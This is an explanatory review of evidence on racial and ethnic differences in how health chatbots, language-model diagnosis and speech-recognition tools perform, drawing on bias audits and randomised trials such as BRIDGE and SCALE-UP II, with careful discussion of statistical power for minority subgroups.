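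The hospital's data did not include ethnicity, so the researchers guessed it from surnames using US census lists. This probably put some Black patients with common English surnames in the White group. Wrong guesses usually make groups look more alike, so they probably don't explain the Asian result. Age may explain part of that result, because the model also did worse in younger patients and the researchers did not adjust the ethnic comparison for age.

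The size of a dataset can also decide whether researchers report a gap. *Building a Machine Learning Model to Predict Postpartum Depression* describes a model that uses health records to predict which women will become depressed after giving birth. At one hospital, the chance that it rated a woman who became depressed as higher risk than one who did not was 72.6% for White patients and 71.3% for Hispanic patients, a difference that was not significant (P = 0.17). A similar difference in a larger dataset was significant (P < 0.01). The model was probably slightly worse for Hispanic women in both places, but the gap is small and may matter little to patients.

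Stored records leave out people who never reached a hospital. They are also harder to use for testing chatbots than for testing programs that read X-rays, because what a patient types depends on what the chatbot has just asked. Researchers therefore cannot simply replay last year's conversations through a new chatbot to see whether it would have done better.

### Changing only the patient's identity

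Economists developed the other design to study hiring. They sent employers identical CVs under White-sounding and Black-sounding names and counted the replies. For a medical version, researchers might describe a 38-year-old with sudden pain in the left side, vomiting and blood in the urine. They would then send the case to a language model once as a Black woman and once as a White man, with every other word the same. If the answers differ consistently, the identity caused the difference. Because each case is its own comparison, differences in how ill people are cannot obscure the result as they do in a trial.

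Early models often failed such tests. Researchers using the Q-Pain dataset found differences in pain treatment by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which GPT-3.5 predicted death rates of 56.5% for White patients and 62.3% for Black patients. These models are now obsolete, and their results are mainly evidence that a model can pick up racial patterns from its training text.

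*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a much larger test that Omar and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million outputs. The models directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often than the reference group. Some LGBTQIA+ groups got recommendations for mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as others did. The models were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled high-income. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained after correction for multiple testing.

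The Black patients in that test mostly got more medical attention, though many people would expect a biased system to give them less. More care can also be harmful, for instance when it includes an unnecessary invasive procedure. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), a similar test on children's emergency cases, therefore separates changes that make a child's urgency rating too high from changes that make it too low.

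Two studies from 2026 tested newer models and found much less bias. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, chose pain because American clinicians treat it less in minority patients than in White patients. They ran 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, some with several settings, and analysed 58,080 responses. They used six cases they had drafted with the help of a language model and 50 that a clinician had written for Q-Pain. Each case appeared with eight patient identities (four races and two sexes), indicated either by a label or only by a name.

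None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was significant after correction across the whole study. On the 50 clinician-written cases, no identity changed the average pain rating by more than 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six differences passed a looser correction within a single model, and all six were higher pain ratings or more opioids for Black patients. The opioid results were less precise, and for some models the share of patients offered an opioid could still differ between groups by as much as 16 percentage points. Responses varied far more between models than by the patient's race. The same White man got the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's.

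The other study, *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 diagnostic puzzles from a radiology journal and collected 123,552 responses. It concludes that the models exhibited racial and sex biases, but its results do not support this. Ten of 216 comparisons by race were significant at the 5% level, without correction for multiple testing, and chance alone would produce about 11. Four of 72 comparisons by sex were significant, which is also about what chance would produce. GPT-5's accuracy on written descriptions stayed between 80.5% and 82.3% whatever the patient's race and sex.

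These results do not prove that newer models have stopped treating patients differently by race. Young and Matthews tested mostly small, cheap models, and their 50 cases were too few to reveal differences as small as those Omar and colleagues could find with 1,000. The studies also addressed different questions. Running Omar's cases through current models would be more convincing. For now, the evidence suggests that a racial label has little effect on how recent models rate pain or diagnose from scans, but it leaves open whether a label still affects who gets sent for urgent care.

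Random variation complicates all these tests, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently. One model in the pain study gave a different rating in 35% of pairs of identical prompts. Young and Matthews therefore compared how often the answer changed when they changed the identity in the prompt with how often it changed when they repeated the same prompt. Changing the identity typically changed the answer half a percentage point more often. Figures reported without this baseline can mislead. Young and Matthews cite a study in which adding demographic details changed 20.3% of answers to medical exam questions, and another in which models changed between 2.5% and 23.7% of their clinical decisions when the prompt stayed the same. The tasks differ, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but random variation probably accounts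 for some of the 20.3%.

### What more prompts can and cannot fix

A trial with only 20 minority participants gives imprecise results, and recruiting more takes time and money. In a swapped-identity test, a researcher can add a thousand fictional Black patients by changing a word. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for the 37,440 responses they bought from commercial services. Tests like theirs can therefore include groups that national polls are too small to report on, such as Native Americans, with no extra difficulty.

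The number of medical cases still limits precision. With six cases, there are 64 possible patterns of which cases favour which patient. The lowest possible P value is 2/64, or 0.031, which occurs when all six cases favour the same patient. Young and Matthews compared seven identities with the White man, so no result from their six cases could remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, however many times they sent each prompt. A team that wants more precision has to write more cases, and clinicians should check them.

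The choice of names can also skew results. One model seemed to rate pain slightly higher for everyone else than for White men. Young and Matthews had used two White male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh, and nearly all of the difference came from Baker. The other patients' ratings were about the same as Walsh's. Researchers using one name per group could have mistaken the effect of Baker's name for a racial difference.

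Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested how much the result of a bias test depends on how the prompts convey race. They sent 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice to GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models. The prompts marked users as Black or White with a label, a first name, an earlier conversation, or African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two kinds of cue led to opposite conclusions about which race did better. A researcher who used only one kind of cue would have differed from the majority conclusion about a third of the time.

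GPT-5.2 identified the user as Black in 99% of prompts with a racial label, 9 to 36% of those with a name, and about 10% of those in dialect. Whether it identified a user as Black or White had no measurable effect on its answers about seeing a doctor. But a model can treat people differently without identifying their race. OLMo 2, one of the open models, never identified users who wrote in dialect as Black, yet it had the largest differences between dialect and standard English.

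Swapped-identity tests leave out most of what determines whether a chatbot helps. Nobody takes the advice, stops using the program or recovers. The tests indicate race with a word or a name and deliberately hold constant language, income, past treatment by doctors and trust in whoever runs the chatbot, all of which go along with race in life. A model that passes could therefore still help one group less than another. Young and Matthews cite a test of emergency triage in which a history of homelessness, psychiatric illness or drug use changed patients' priority for the worse, but race did not. Black Americans are more likely than White Americans to become homeless, so such a model could disadvantage them even though race doesn't change its decisions.

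Most of these tests also use a single message and require a short answer in a fixed format. A real patient can ask a follow-up question or leave out an important symptom. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, Omar's team plans to simulate longer clinical conversations and to try models in hospitals.

### Patients' own words and languages

Patients describe their illness differently from doctors, and this may matter more than a racial label. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a language model to retell each of 1,000 American medical exam cases in three styles. The first was a clinician's, the second described the illness alongside money and work problems, and the third drew on family, tradition and bodily metaphor. Twelve open models answered 63.5% of the questions correctly in the first style, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the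 third. On average, the two patient styles led to 26% more wrong answers than the clinician's style.

In one case, a man with dementia says he does not see "phantoms or spirits that are not there"; in the clinical version, the wording is "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models diagnosed him correctly from the clinical version. From the patient's version, eight of the 11 chose a form of dementia in which people have hallucinations.

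Three physicians checked 100 of the cases and found no lost or altered facts. But the patients' versions were more than twice as long, often contained extra details, and seemed less realistic to the physicians, so the style of speech may not be the only cause of the gap. The models were also small, and larger ones may do better, though Singh and colleagues saw no improvement with size among the models they tested. Asking each model to rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary before answering halved the gap.

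Studies of other languages have mixed results. *MIRA* (2026) compared health answers in Chinese and English from five models, and the Chinese answers were not uniformly worse. The user's wording had a more consistent effect. When it suggested that the user knew little about health, all five models gave less complete answers, which were accurate but left out information the user needed to judge the situation or decide what to do next.

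*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) tested models from the Chinese company Alibaba that interview patients before they see a doctor. The interviews covered more of the points in the diagnostic guidelines in Korean, but the models reached the right diagnosis more often in English, even though they kept asking about a single symptom. Chinese and Korean have plenty of written text to train on, so these results are weak evidence about Bengali or Somali.

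AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the doctor's notes, can also pass on an interpreter's mistakes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two commercial products with scripted mistakes by an interpreter between English and Spanish, and more than half of the mistakes ended up in the notes. Mistakes in translating the Spanish-speaking patient reached the notes more often than mistakes in translating the doctor. A doctor who reads the notes later may have no way to tell that the patient said something else.

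### Speech recognition by accent and dialect

People who find reading or typing hard may prefer to talk to a chatbot, which then has to recognise their speech. Researchers measure this with the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number actually spoken. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports these error rates for recordings from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

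| System | White | African American | Mexican American | Yakama (Native American) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 13% | 12% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Google | 16% | 26% | 21% | 23% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 35% | 23% |

The choice of system matters as much as the speaker's ethnicity. Amazon's system made fewer errors for every minority group than Apple's made for White speakers. A health service could therefore help minority patients a lot by choosing its speech software carefully, although its own patients may sound different from the people in these recordings.

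*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) cites an evaluation of 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025, in which the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink. Mojarad and Tang also ran five systems on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers and looked at two regular features of African American English. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", raised the error rate for the whole sentence. Shortening the end of a word, as in "tes" for "test", mainly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions of the same system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently handle either feature better, which may help explain why the gap has not reliably shrunk.

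Medical conversations are harder to transcribe than interviews. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four systems on recordings of nurses visiting patients at home. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that Amazon's general transcription service had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients in this test. All four systems did worse for Black patients, and according to *Beyond Time Saved* the differences were largest in emotional and social language. A mental health chatbot most needs to get those words right. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) cites a clinical study in Germany that also found higher error rates for speakers born abroad.

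Repeated errors also affect whether people keep using a tool. Mojarad and Tang cite interviews and diaries of African American users, who felt that the technology was not made for them and changed how they spoke so it would recognize their words. Typing avoids the problem, but only for people who are comfortable writing about their health.

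## Randomised trials in which minorities are a small share

Randomised trials decide by chance who gets the chatbot, so if those people end up healthier or reach more care than the others, the chatbot is the likely reason. Tests on stored records or invented patients cannot provide that kind of evidence. Four recent trials tested chatbots for depression and anxiety, and a fifth, much larger trial, BRIDGE, tested one that prepares people for a genetic test of cancer risk. All five were designed to compare whole groups of participants, and none was large enough to show reliably whether a chatbot's effect differed between ethnic groups.

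### Chatbots for depression and anxiety

Researchers at Dartmouth College ran what the college's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes as the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. According to Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the trial used a national campaign of Meta ads to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Some got the chatbot, Therabot, on their phones, and the others went on a waiting list. (Dartmouth gives the number of participants as 106, apparently counting only those who got Therabot.) Symptoms of all three conditions fell more with Therabot than on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

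This supports the claim that a chatbot can be better than no care, at least for people who answer an advertisement. But a trial of 210 people is too small to compare ethnic groups, whatever its ethnic mix. Even if half of the participants had belonged to minorities, the difference in benefit between the two groups would have had a margin of error of about 0.54 standard deviations, which is as large as the entire effect of many treatments. If Black people had joined in proportion to their share of the US population, the trial would have had about 28 Black participants, or 14 in each arm, spread over three health conditions.

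The Woebot trial had a tougher comparison. Woebot is a chatbot that leads people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and its makers had run it on a script for years. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who all worked for the company, randomly assigned 160 American adults to a new version that used a language model (81 people) or a scripted version with the same features (79 people). Each person used the app for two weeks in late 2023.

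Users were about equally satisfied with both versions and felt equally close to them. They agreed that the generative version had understood their problem in 98% of cases, compared with 69% for the script. Staff read all 2,207 replies written by the language model and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis or broke their other rules. There were no serious adverse events. Campellone and colleagues studied people's experience of using the app and did not compare changes in depression or anxiety. They had too few participants to test for differences between the arms, even in the whole sample.

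Of the 160 participants, 47 were Black (29%, about twice the national share), 17 were Hispanic and eight were Asian. Campellone and colleagues report no results by ethnicity. A comparison of satisfaction between the 22 Black users of the generative version and the 25 Black users of the script would have had a margin of error of 0.57 standard deviations. The safety result is also weak for this group, because even if none of 22 people has a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

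One participant wrote to the generative version in Spanish, and it replied in Spanish three times. The reviewers classed these replies as undesired behaviour, and Campellone and colleagues suggest extra rules for such cases. Their caution is understandable, because the trial admitted only people who could read and write English. But such rules could remove a feature that supporters consider one of the main advantages of chatbots for minority patients.

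*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (2026) reports the largest of the four trials. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, who ran it, work for Limbic, a London company whose app, Limbic Care, delivers therapy exercises through conversation with a language model. They recruited 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores and gave 322 of them the app for six weeks. The other 218 got a digital workbook with the same exercises as static pages.

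App users opened the app 2.4 times as often as workbook users opened the workbook, and spent 3.8 times as long using it, about 61 minutes compared with 16. Their symptoms did not improve more, so judging the app by minutes of use alone would have been misleading. Anxiety fell by 2.5 points on a 21-point scale with the app and by 3.1 points with the workbook, and depression fell by 2.7 points with each. People who chose the app's guided sessions, which imitate a meeting with a therapist, improved more in anxiety than other app users, but they may have been more motivated to begin with. The trial had no untreated group, so it also cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

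About 70% of participants in each arm were White, and McFadyen and colleagues report no effect by ethnicity in the main text. The remaining 30% was about 98 app users and 62 workbook users. A comparison of these two groups would have a margin of error of about 1.3 points on the anxiety scale. If a third of each group were Black, the margin for Black participants would be about 2.2 points, nearly as large as the app users' whole improvement.

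Kuta, Novak and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (April 2026), randomly assigned 185 English-speaking adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Including ChatGPT brings the comparison closer to what people do at home and can show whether a specialised product adds anything beyond it. The trial was a pilot, with about 62 people per group. If a fifth of them belonged to ethnic minorities, each group would include about 12 minority participants, and a comparison between two groups of that size would have a margin of error of 0.8 standard deviations.

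### Diverse volunteers who are unusual in other ways

The Woebot trial suggests that recruiting online can bring in plenty of Black participants. But 60% of its participants had a college or graduate degree, 80% already used AI, and everyone had to own a smartphone. Only 23 of the 160 (14%) were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national poll that Campellone and colleagues cite.

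All the participants in the Limbic trial came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. The researchers paid them £9 an hour to fill in weekly questionnaires, plus a £3 bonus for completing all six, and 83% were still answering in the last week. They did not pay people to use the app or the workbook, so the usage figures are more realistic than the retention figures. About 53% of participants had been in therapy before, so they had already got past the barriers that chatbots are meant to remove, though perhaps with difficulty. The trial excluded anyone who was in therapy at the time, drank ten or more units of alcohol a week, or reported a risk of self-harm.

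It is unclear how much this matters. Motivated volunteers probably use both the app and the workbook more than ordinary patients would, so the comparison between them may still be fair. The bigger problem is that education, earlier therapy and comfort with AI could each change how well a chatbot works. Neither trial's main article reports these by ethnicity, so readers cannot tell whether, for instance, the 47 Black participants in the Woebot trial were mostly graduates who already used ChatGPT.

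### The BRIDGE trial

BRIDGE compared two ways of delivering an ordinary clinical service, so the ethics board let the researchers include patients without asking for their consent. The results include patients who ignored every message, which makes the trial a much better guide than a trial of volunteers to what happens when a health system offers its patients a chatbot.

Software searched patient records at the University of Utah and NYU Langone Health in New York for people who had never had cancer but whose family history qualified them for genetic testing. Between 2020 and 2023 the researchers randomly selected 5,302 of these patients. Of the 3,073 who were eligible, they assigned 1,554 to a chatbot and 1,519 to a genetic counsellor. Both groups got a message through the patient portal recommending genetic services, then a reminder and up to two phone calls if they did not respond. The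 counsellor group's message invited them to book an appointment, usually by phone.

The chatbot group got a link to a scripted conversation. It opened with a video of a genetic counsellor, then took patients through a core set of facts, with nine points where they could ask for more detail. They could also type their own questions. At the end the chatbot asked whether they wanted a test. A human assistant phoned those who said yes to confirm the decision, then ordered a kit for collecting saliva at home.

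*Uptake* here means how many patients took each step. *Uptake of Cancer Genetic Services for Chatbot vs Standard-of-Care Delivery Models* has these results:

| Step | Chatbot | Counsellor | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chat or booked an appointment | 31.0% | 29.2% | 1.7 (−1.5 to 5.0) |
| Finished the chat or attended the appointment | 25.7% | 23.8% | 2.0 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
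| Ordered a test | 15.0% | 18.1% | −3.1 (−5.7 to −0.5) |
| Completed a test | 12.3% | 13.6% | −1.3 (−3.7 to 1.1) |

The researchers decided in advance to treat the two services as equivalent if they differed by less than 11 percentage points on finishing the chat or appointment and by less than 5 on completing a test. The results met both standards. The 11-point limit is generous, since it would allow a chatbot to cut attendance from 24% to 13%, but the observed interval is far from that. Fewer people in the chatbot group ordered a test, but a larger share of those who did completed it (82% compared with 75%), so the gap in completed tests was smaller than the gap in orders.

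On average, a scripted chatbot can replace the first conversation with a genetic counsellor and leave the number of people tested about the same. That could free counsellors for patients who need them more. Only eight people who started the chat asked to see a counsellor.

The trial is less encouraging about whether chatbots bring in people who would otherwise stay away. About 70% of each group never started, and hardly more people opened the chat than booked an appointment, even though the chatbot was convenient. In *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services*, Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues (2025) found from the logs that 261 of 468 chats (56%) began between 6 p.m. and 10 a.m., when most clinics are closed for much of the time. The counsellor group also got messages and phone calls, however, so the trial cannot show how the chatbot would compare with a clinic that waits for patients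 to come forward. Uptake also does not show benefit, since a genetic test improves health only if patients act on the result.

### What BRIDGE could detect among Black and Latinx patients

The researchers knew the race or ethnicity of 2,792 patients, of whom 204 were Black and 317 Latinx. These numbers are far larger than in the Woebot trial, but the main article reports uptake only overall and for each of the two health systems.

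The split by health system matters because 187 of the 204 Black patients were at NYU. In Utah, 14.2% of patients in each group completed a test. At NYU, 10.6% did so with the chatbot and 13.0% with a counsellor, and the interval for the difference (−5.6 to 0.7) was too wide to establish equivalence. This is not evidence that the chatbot worked worse for Black patients, who made up only about one in seven of the NYU patients whose race was known. But the more reassuring result, from Utah, included only 17 Black patients.

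How much could the trial have shown about Black patients alone? The standard error of a difference between two percentages is

√[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the share of patients who take the step, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in the two groups. There were 103 Black patients in the chatbot group and 101 in the counsellor group. If p were 50%, the standard error would be 7 points and the margin 13 to 14 points either way. At the rates that BRIDGE actually observed, about 25% for finishing the chat or appointment and 13% for completing a test, the margins are somewhat smaller:

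| Group | Chatbot + counsellor | Margin for finishing chat or appointment | Margin for completing a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,554 + 1,519 | ±3 points | ±2 points |
| White | 1,055 + 1,039 | ±4 | ±3 |
| Latinx | 165 + 152 | ±9 | ±7 |
| Black | 103 + 101 | ±12 | ±9 |
| Preferred a language other than English | 21 + 18 | ±27 | ±21 |

Even if 24% of Black patients in each group had finished the chat or appointment, the chatbot's true effect could be to cut that share to 12% or raise it to 36%.

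The trial also had too few Black patients to show equivalence by its own standard. Its equivalence limit for test completion was 5 points, but the margin of error for Black patients is about 9 points, so even identical rates in the two groups would not have counted as equivalent. The researchers would have needed about 1,900 Black patients for an 80% chance of confirming equivalence.

Showing that the chatbot narrows a gap would be harder still. By the power formula, a trial of this size could reliably detect a narrower gap only if the chatbot raised the share of Black patients finishing by about 18 percentage points more than the share of White patients. If it did nothing for White patients, the share of Black patients finishing would have to rise from 24% to 42%. That is unlikely when the average effect is 2 points.

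### Later analyses of the BRIDGE data

The BRIDGE team was interested in ethnic differences from the start. Its protocol, *Comparing models of delivery for cancer genetics services*, includes the goal of delivering services effectively across population subgroups. During enrolment, Healthcare Innovation's *Project Uses OpenCDS, Chatbots to Broaden Genetic Testing's Reach* reported that the researchers planned to explore how race, ethnicity and location changed the effects.

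Yi and colleagues studied people who opened the chat. Dividing their counts by the number of patients in each group whom the trial assigned to the chatbot shows that 33% of Black patients, 34% of Latinx patients and 31% of White patients opened it. The figure for Black patients has a margin of error of 9 percentage points. By contrast, in an earlier study that Yi and colleagues cite, Black patients were less likely than others to engage with a genetics chatbot. One possible reason for the difference is that BRIDGE staff phoned people who did not respond.

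Black patients may have been more likely to leave the chat before finishing. Of the 34 who started, 24 finished (71%), compared with 275 of 323 White patients (85%) and 48 of 56 Latinx patients (86%). Ten Black patients left, about five more than if they had dropped out at the same rate as White patients. After adjustment for age, family history and other characteristics, the odds ratio for finishing was 0.50 for Black compared with White patients, with an interval from 0.19 to 1.27.

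Yi and colleagues conclude that sociodemographic factors were not associated with how people used the chatbot, which they say potentially indicates its "scalability across diverse populations". The interval does not support this, because it is compatible with Black patients having anywhere from a fifth of White patients' odds of finishing to slightly better odds. Only eight Spanish-speaking patients started, too few for a usable estimate in most of the analyses. The logs cover only the chatbot group, so even a clear ethnic difference in them would not show whether Black patients would have done better with a counsellor.

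*Social vulnerability and genetic service utilization among unaffected BRIDGE trial patients* (Bather, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) did compare the two services, grouping 2,760 patients by how disadvantaged their neighbourhoods were. The researchers expected patients from disadvantaged areas to use genetic services less, and the chatbot to reduce this gap because it requires no travel or time off work. Neighbourhood is a rough substitute for ethnicity, since Black patients made up 21% of those in the most disadvantaged areas and 3% of those in the least disadvantaged.

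The trial found no significant sign that the gap between areas depended on the service, but the researchers acknowledge that they may have had too little power to detect such an effect. The figures support that concern. About 24% of patients in the most disadvantaged areas finished the chat or appointment, compared with 26% in the least disadvantaged areas. The chatbot could at most have closed a gap of about two percentage points, and the margin of error on any change in that gap was roughly nine points.

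*Genetic Test Ordering After Chatbot-Based Versus Standard Pre-Test Genetic Counseling* (May 2026) addresses the question most directly. It uses the individual records of all 3,073 patients to examine whether the chatbot's association with ordering a test differed by race, ethnicity or preferred language. Ordering is a sensible outcome to choose because it is the step at which the chatbot group did worse overall. But the subgroups are the same size as before, so any estimate of how much the chatbot's effect differs between Black and White patients has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, more than three times the average effect of 3.1 points. For the 39 patients who preferred a language other than English, the margin is more than 20 points.

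Kaphingst (2025) deposited the trial's data, *Broadening the Reach, Impact, and Delivery of Genetic Services (BRIDGE)*, in a research archive at the University of Michigan, so other researchers can now do similar work. Further analyses of these patients alone will have the same limit, but another team could combine their records with those from a later trial.

### How far reviewers trust the trials

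Reviewers mostly doubt that the results apply widely. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health* (Feng, Li and Wake, 2026) covers 20 studies published between late 2022 and September 2024. Twelve of them involved no patients, and only two were randomised trials. In one, the chatbot QuitBot helped people stop smoking, and in the other, Mind Tutor, an app for students, did not improve their wellbeing. Feng and colleagues criticise the studies for using small, homogeneous groups from particular places, and call for randomised trials in more culturally and demographically diverse settings.

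Even two trials may be an overcount, because Feng and colleagues meant to review only chatbots based on language models, yet they describe Mind Tutor as choosing from a fixed library of content and generating no text. Their criticism about homogeneous groups fits the Woebot and Limbic trials less well. Both recruited across the United States, and the Woebot trial had a higher share of Black participants than the country does. Participants in the two trials were alike mainly in being comfortable with technology and willing to join a study.

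A 2025 review, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, covers 20 studies of chatbots that offer support or therapy. Sixteen were aimed at the general population, and five focused on vulnerable or underserved groups, namely psychiatric outpatients, LGBTQ people, survivors of sexual harassment, children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and older adults. None of those groups is defined by ethnicity. In genetics, Yi and colleagues cite a review in which only two of seven chatbot studies gave detailed data on patients' age, race, ethnicity and sex.

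### Trials of chatbots that people no longer use

Feng and colleagues also point out that companies can update a language model during a study without telling anyone, so the first and last participants may not be using the same product. Limbic avoided this by fixing its model version. Fixing the version makes a trial easier to interpret, but the tested version goes out of date while researchers analyse their data and look for a publisher.

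Trial results appear slowly compared with how fast the technology changes. The Woebot trial enrolled its last participant in October 2023 and was published in May 2025. Its main language model, text-davinci-003, was a generation older than GPT-4. The Limbic trial finished in July 2024 and was published in January 2026. The BRIDGE chatbot followed a script that researchers wrote before the trial began in 2020.

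Newer chatbots might work better or worse for minority patients than the BRIDGE script did. They can converse in far more languages than the script, which existed only in English and Spanish, and the recent models that Young and Matthews tested rated pain much the same whatever the patient's race. But every BRIDGE patient saw the same core facts, which specialists had approved beforehand. A language model can vary its explanation with the way a person writes, which could help some patients and mislead others. A health system that replaced the script with a language model could not assume that its testing rates would stay the same, even for White patients.

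## Studies built for minority patients

Researchers can avoid the small-subgroup problem by enrolling only, or mostly, the group they want to learn about. If all 200 people in the hypothetical depression trial belonged to the minority, the standard error of the chatbot's effect on them would be 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.45. The team would learn whether the chatbot helps minority patients and roughly how much.

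But the team would not learn whether the chatbot helps minority patients more than majority patients, because nobody from the majority took part. The researchers could compare their result with one from a separate trial in majority patients, but the two trials would probably differ in recruitment, timing and comparison group as well as in ethnicity. The missing comparison matters less if a health system plans to offer the chatbot only in clinics that serve mainly minority patients, because any benefit there would narrow the gap between the groups, whatever the chatbot might have done for other people.

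### Text messages against a chatbot in Utah

SCALE-UP II offered free Covid-19 home tests to patients of community health centres in Utah. Del Fiol, Kuzmenko and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Based Digital Health Interventions to Deliver at-Home COVID-19 Testing*, report that 54% of the 33,556 patients were Latino and 61% were uninsured. The ethics board let the researchers enrol patients without asking for consent, as in BRIDGE.

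Patients first got a text asking whether they had a smartphone. The researchers randomly assigned the 2,117 who said yes to one of two ways of ordering a test kit, both offered in English or Spanish according to the patient's medical record. One group could order by replying "YES" to a text. The other got a text with a link to a scripted chatbot, which offered information about when to test, how accurate the tests are and what to do about the result. Patients could ask the chatbot for a kit at any point. Both groups got reminders every 10 or 30 days.

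The researchers expected the chatbot to do better, but it did much worse:

| Outcome | Chatbot (1,051 people) | Text messages (1,066 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot or replied to the text | 309 (29.4%) | 625 (58.6%) |
| Ordered a test kit | 174 (16.6%) | 555 (52.1%) |
| Asked for the messages to stop | 56 (5.3%) | 50 (4.7%) |

People in the chatbot group were about a third as likely to order a kit (risk ratio 0.32, interval 0.27 to 0.38).

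Del Fiol and colleagues' main article gives no results by ethnicity, but the chatbot group had 572 Latino patients and the text group had 586. If they ordered at the same rates as everyone else, the difference among Latino patients would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The overall difference was 35 points, so text messages almost certainly worked better for Latino patients too.

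The chatbot's logs support this. Pierce, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement with a Chatbot-based Intervention*, found that 166 Latino patients opened the chatbot, 29% of those assigned to it, so at most 29% could have ordered a kit through it. If text messages did no better among Latino patients, at most 29% of those in the text group ordered a kit, and at least 80% of the other patients in that group would have had to order one, which is hard to believe. The trial cannot support a similar conclusion about Black patients, because only 19 took part in this comparison.

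The result is also limited because everyone in the comparison had already answered a text message from their clinic. They made up only 6.3% of the eligible patients, and they were older than the rest (49 on average, compared with 42) and more often women. Among the other 31,439 patients, who also got text messages but no chatbot, 5.1% ordered a kit. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how to reach people who ignore texts, though a chatbot sent as a link in a text seems unlikely to reach them.

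The researchers had also planned to measure whether people used a test, but too few patients answered the follow-up question and response rates differed between the groups. They therefore switched to counting kit orders before they looked at the results. Only 195 of the 2,117 patients reported using a test, so the trial is weak evidence about anything that happened after patients got access to kits, though it is good evidence about access itself.

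### Counting openers or everyone assigned

Pierce and colleagues looked only at the 309 people who opened the chatbot, and their conclusion is much more favourable than the trial's. They describe ordering as high among patients who interacted with the chatbot, and conclude that chatbots may be a viable way to reach underserved populations. Their figures come from the same trial, although they count 170 orders where the trial article counts 174. What changes is the number of people they divide by:

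| Group counted | People | Ordered a kit |
|---|---|---|
| Went past the chatbot's introduction | 196 | 87% |
| Opened the chatbot | 309 | 55% |
| Assigned to the chatbot | 1,051 | 16% |
| Assigned to text messages | 1,066 | 52% |

Comparing the 55% with the 52% unfairly favours the chatbot, because the 309 openers had shown some interest by clicking on the link, while the 52% includes people who ignored every text message. Random assignment made the two full groups alike at the start, and dropping the 742 people who never opened the chatbot undoes that. Researchers who count only people who responded should do so in both groups, which gives 55% for the chatbot and 89% for text messages. That comparison is no longer randomised, but it also favours the texts.

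Pierce and colleagues make a similar mistake when they call their Covid-19 chatbot's 55% completion rate relatively high next to the 26% of BRIDGE patients who finished the genetics chat. The 55% is a share of people who opened the chatbot, while the 26% is a share of everyone assigned to one. The Covid-19 chatbot's matching figure for everyone assigned is 16%. Among people who opened the BRIDGE chatbot, about 83% finished.

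Figures on the people who open a chatbot help show where it loses them. In SCALE-UP II, 113 people (37% of those who opened the chatbot) never got past a short introduction on how to use it. Most of the others went on to order tests, typically in about a minute. Only one person looked at the educational material, probably because most people had heard enough about Covid-19 tests by December 2022, when the trial began. The researchers had put a lot of work into that material. *Understanding capability, opportunity, and motivation for at-home COVID-19 testing in underserved populations* describes interviews with patients from the groups hit hardest by the pandemic about their beliefs, goals and feelings about testing.

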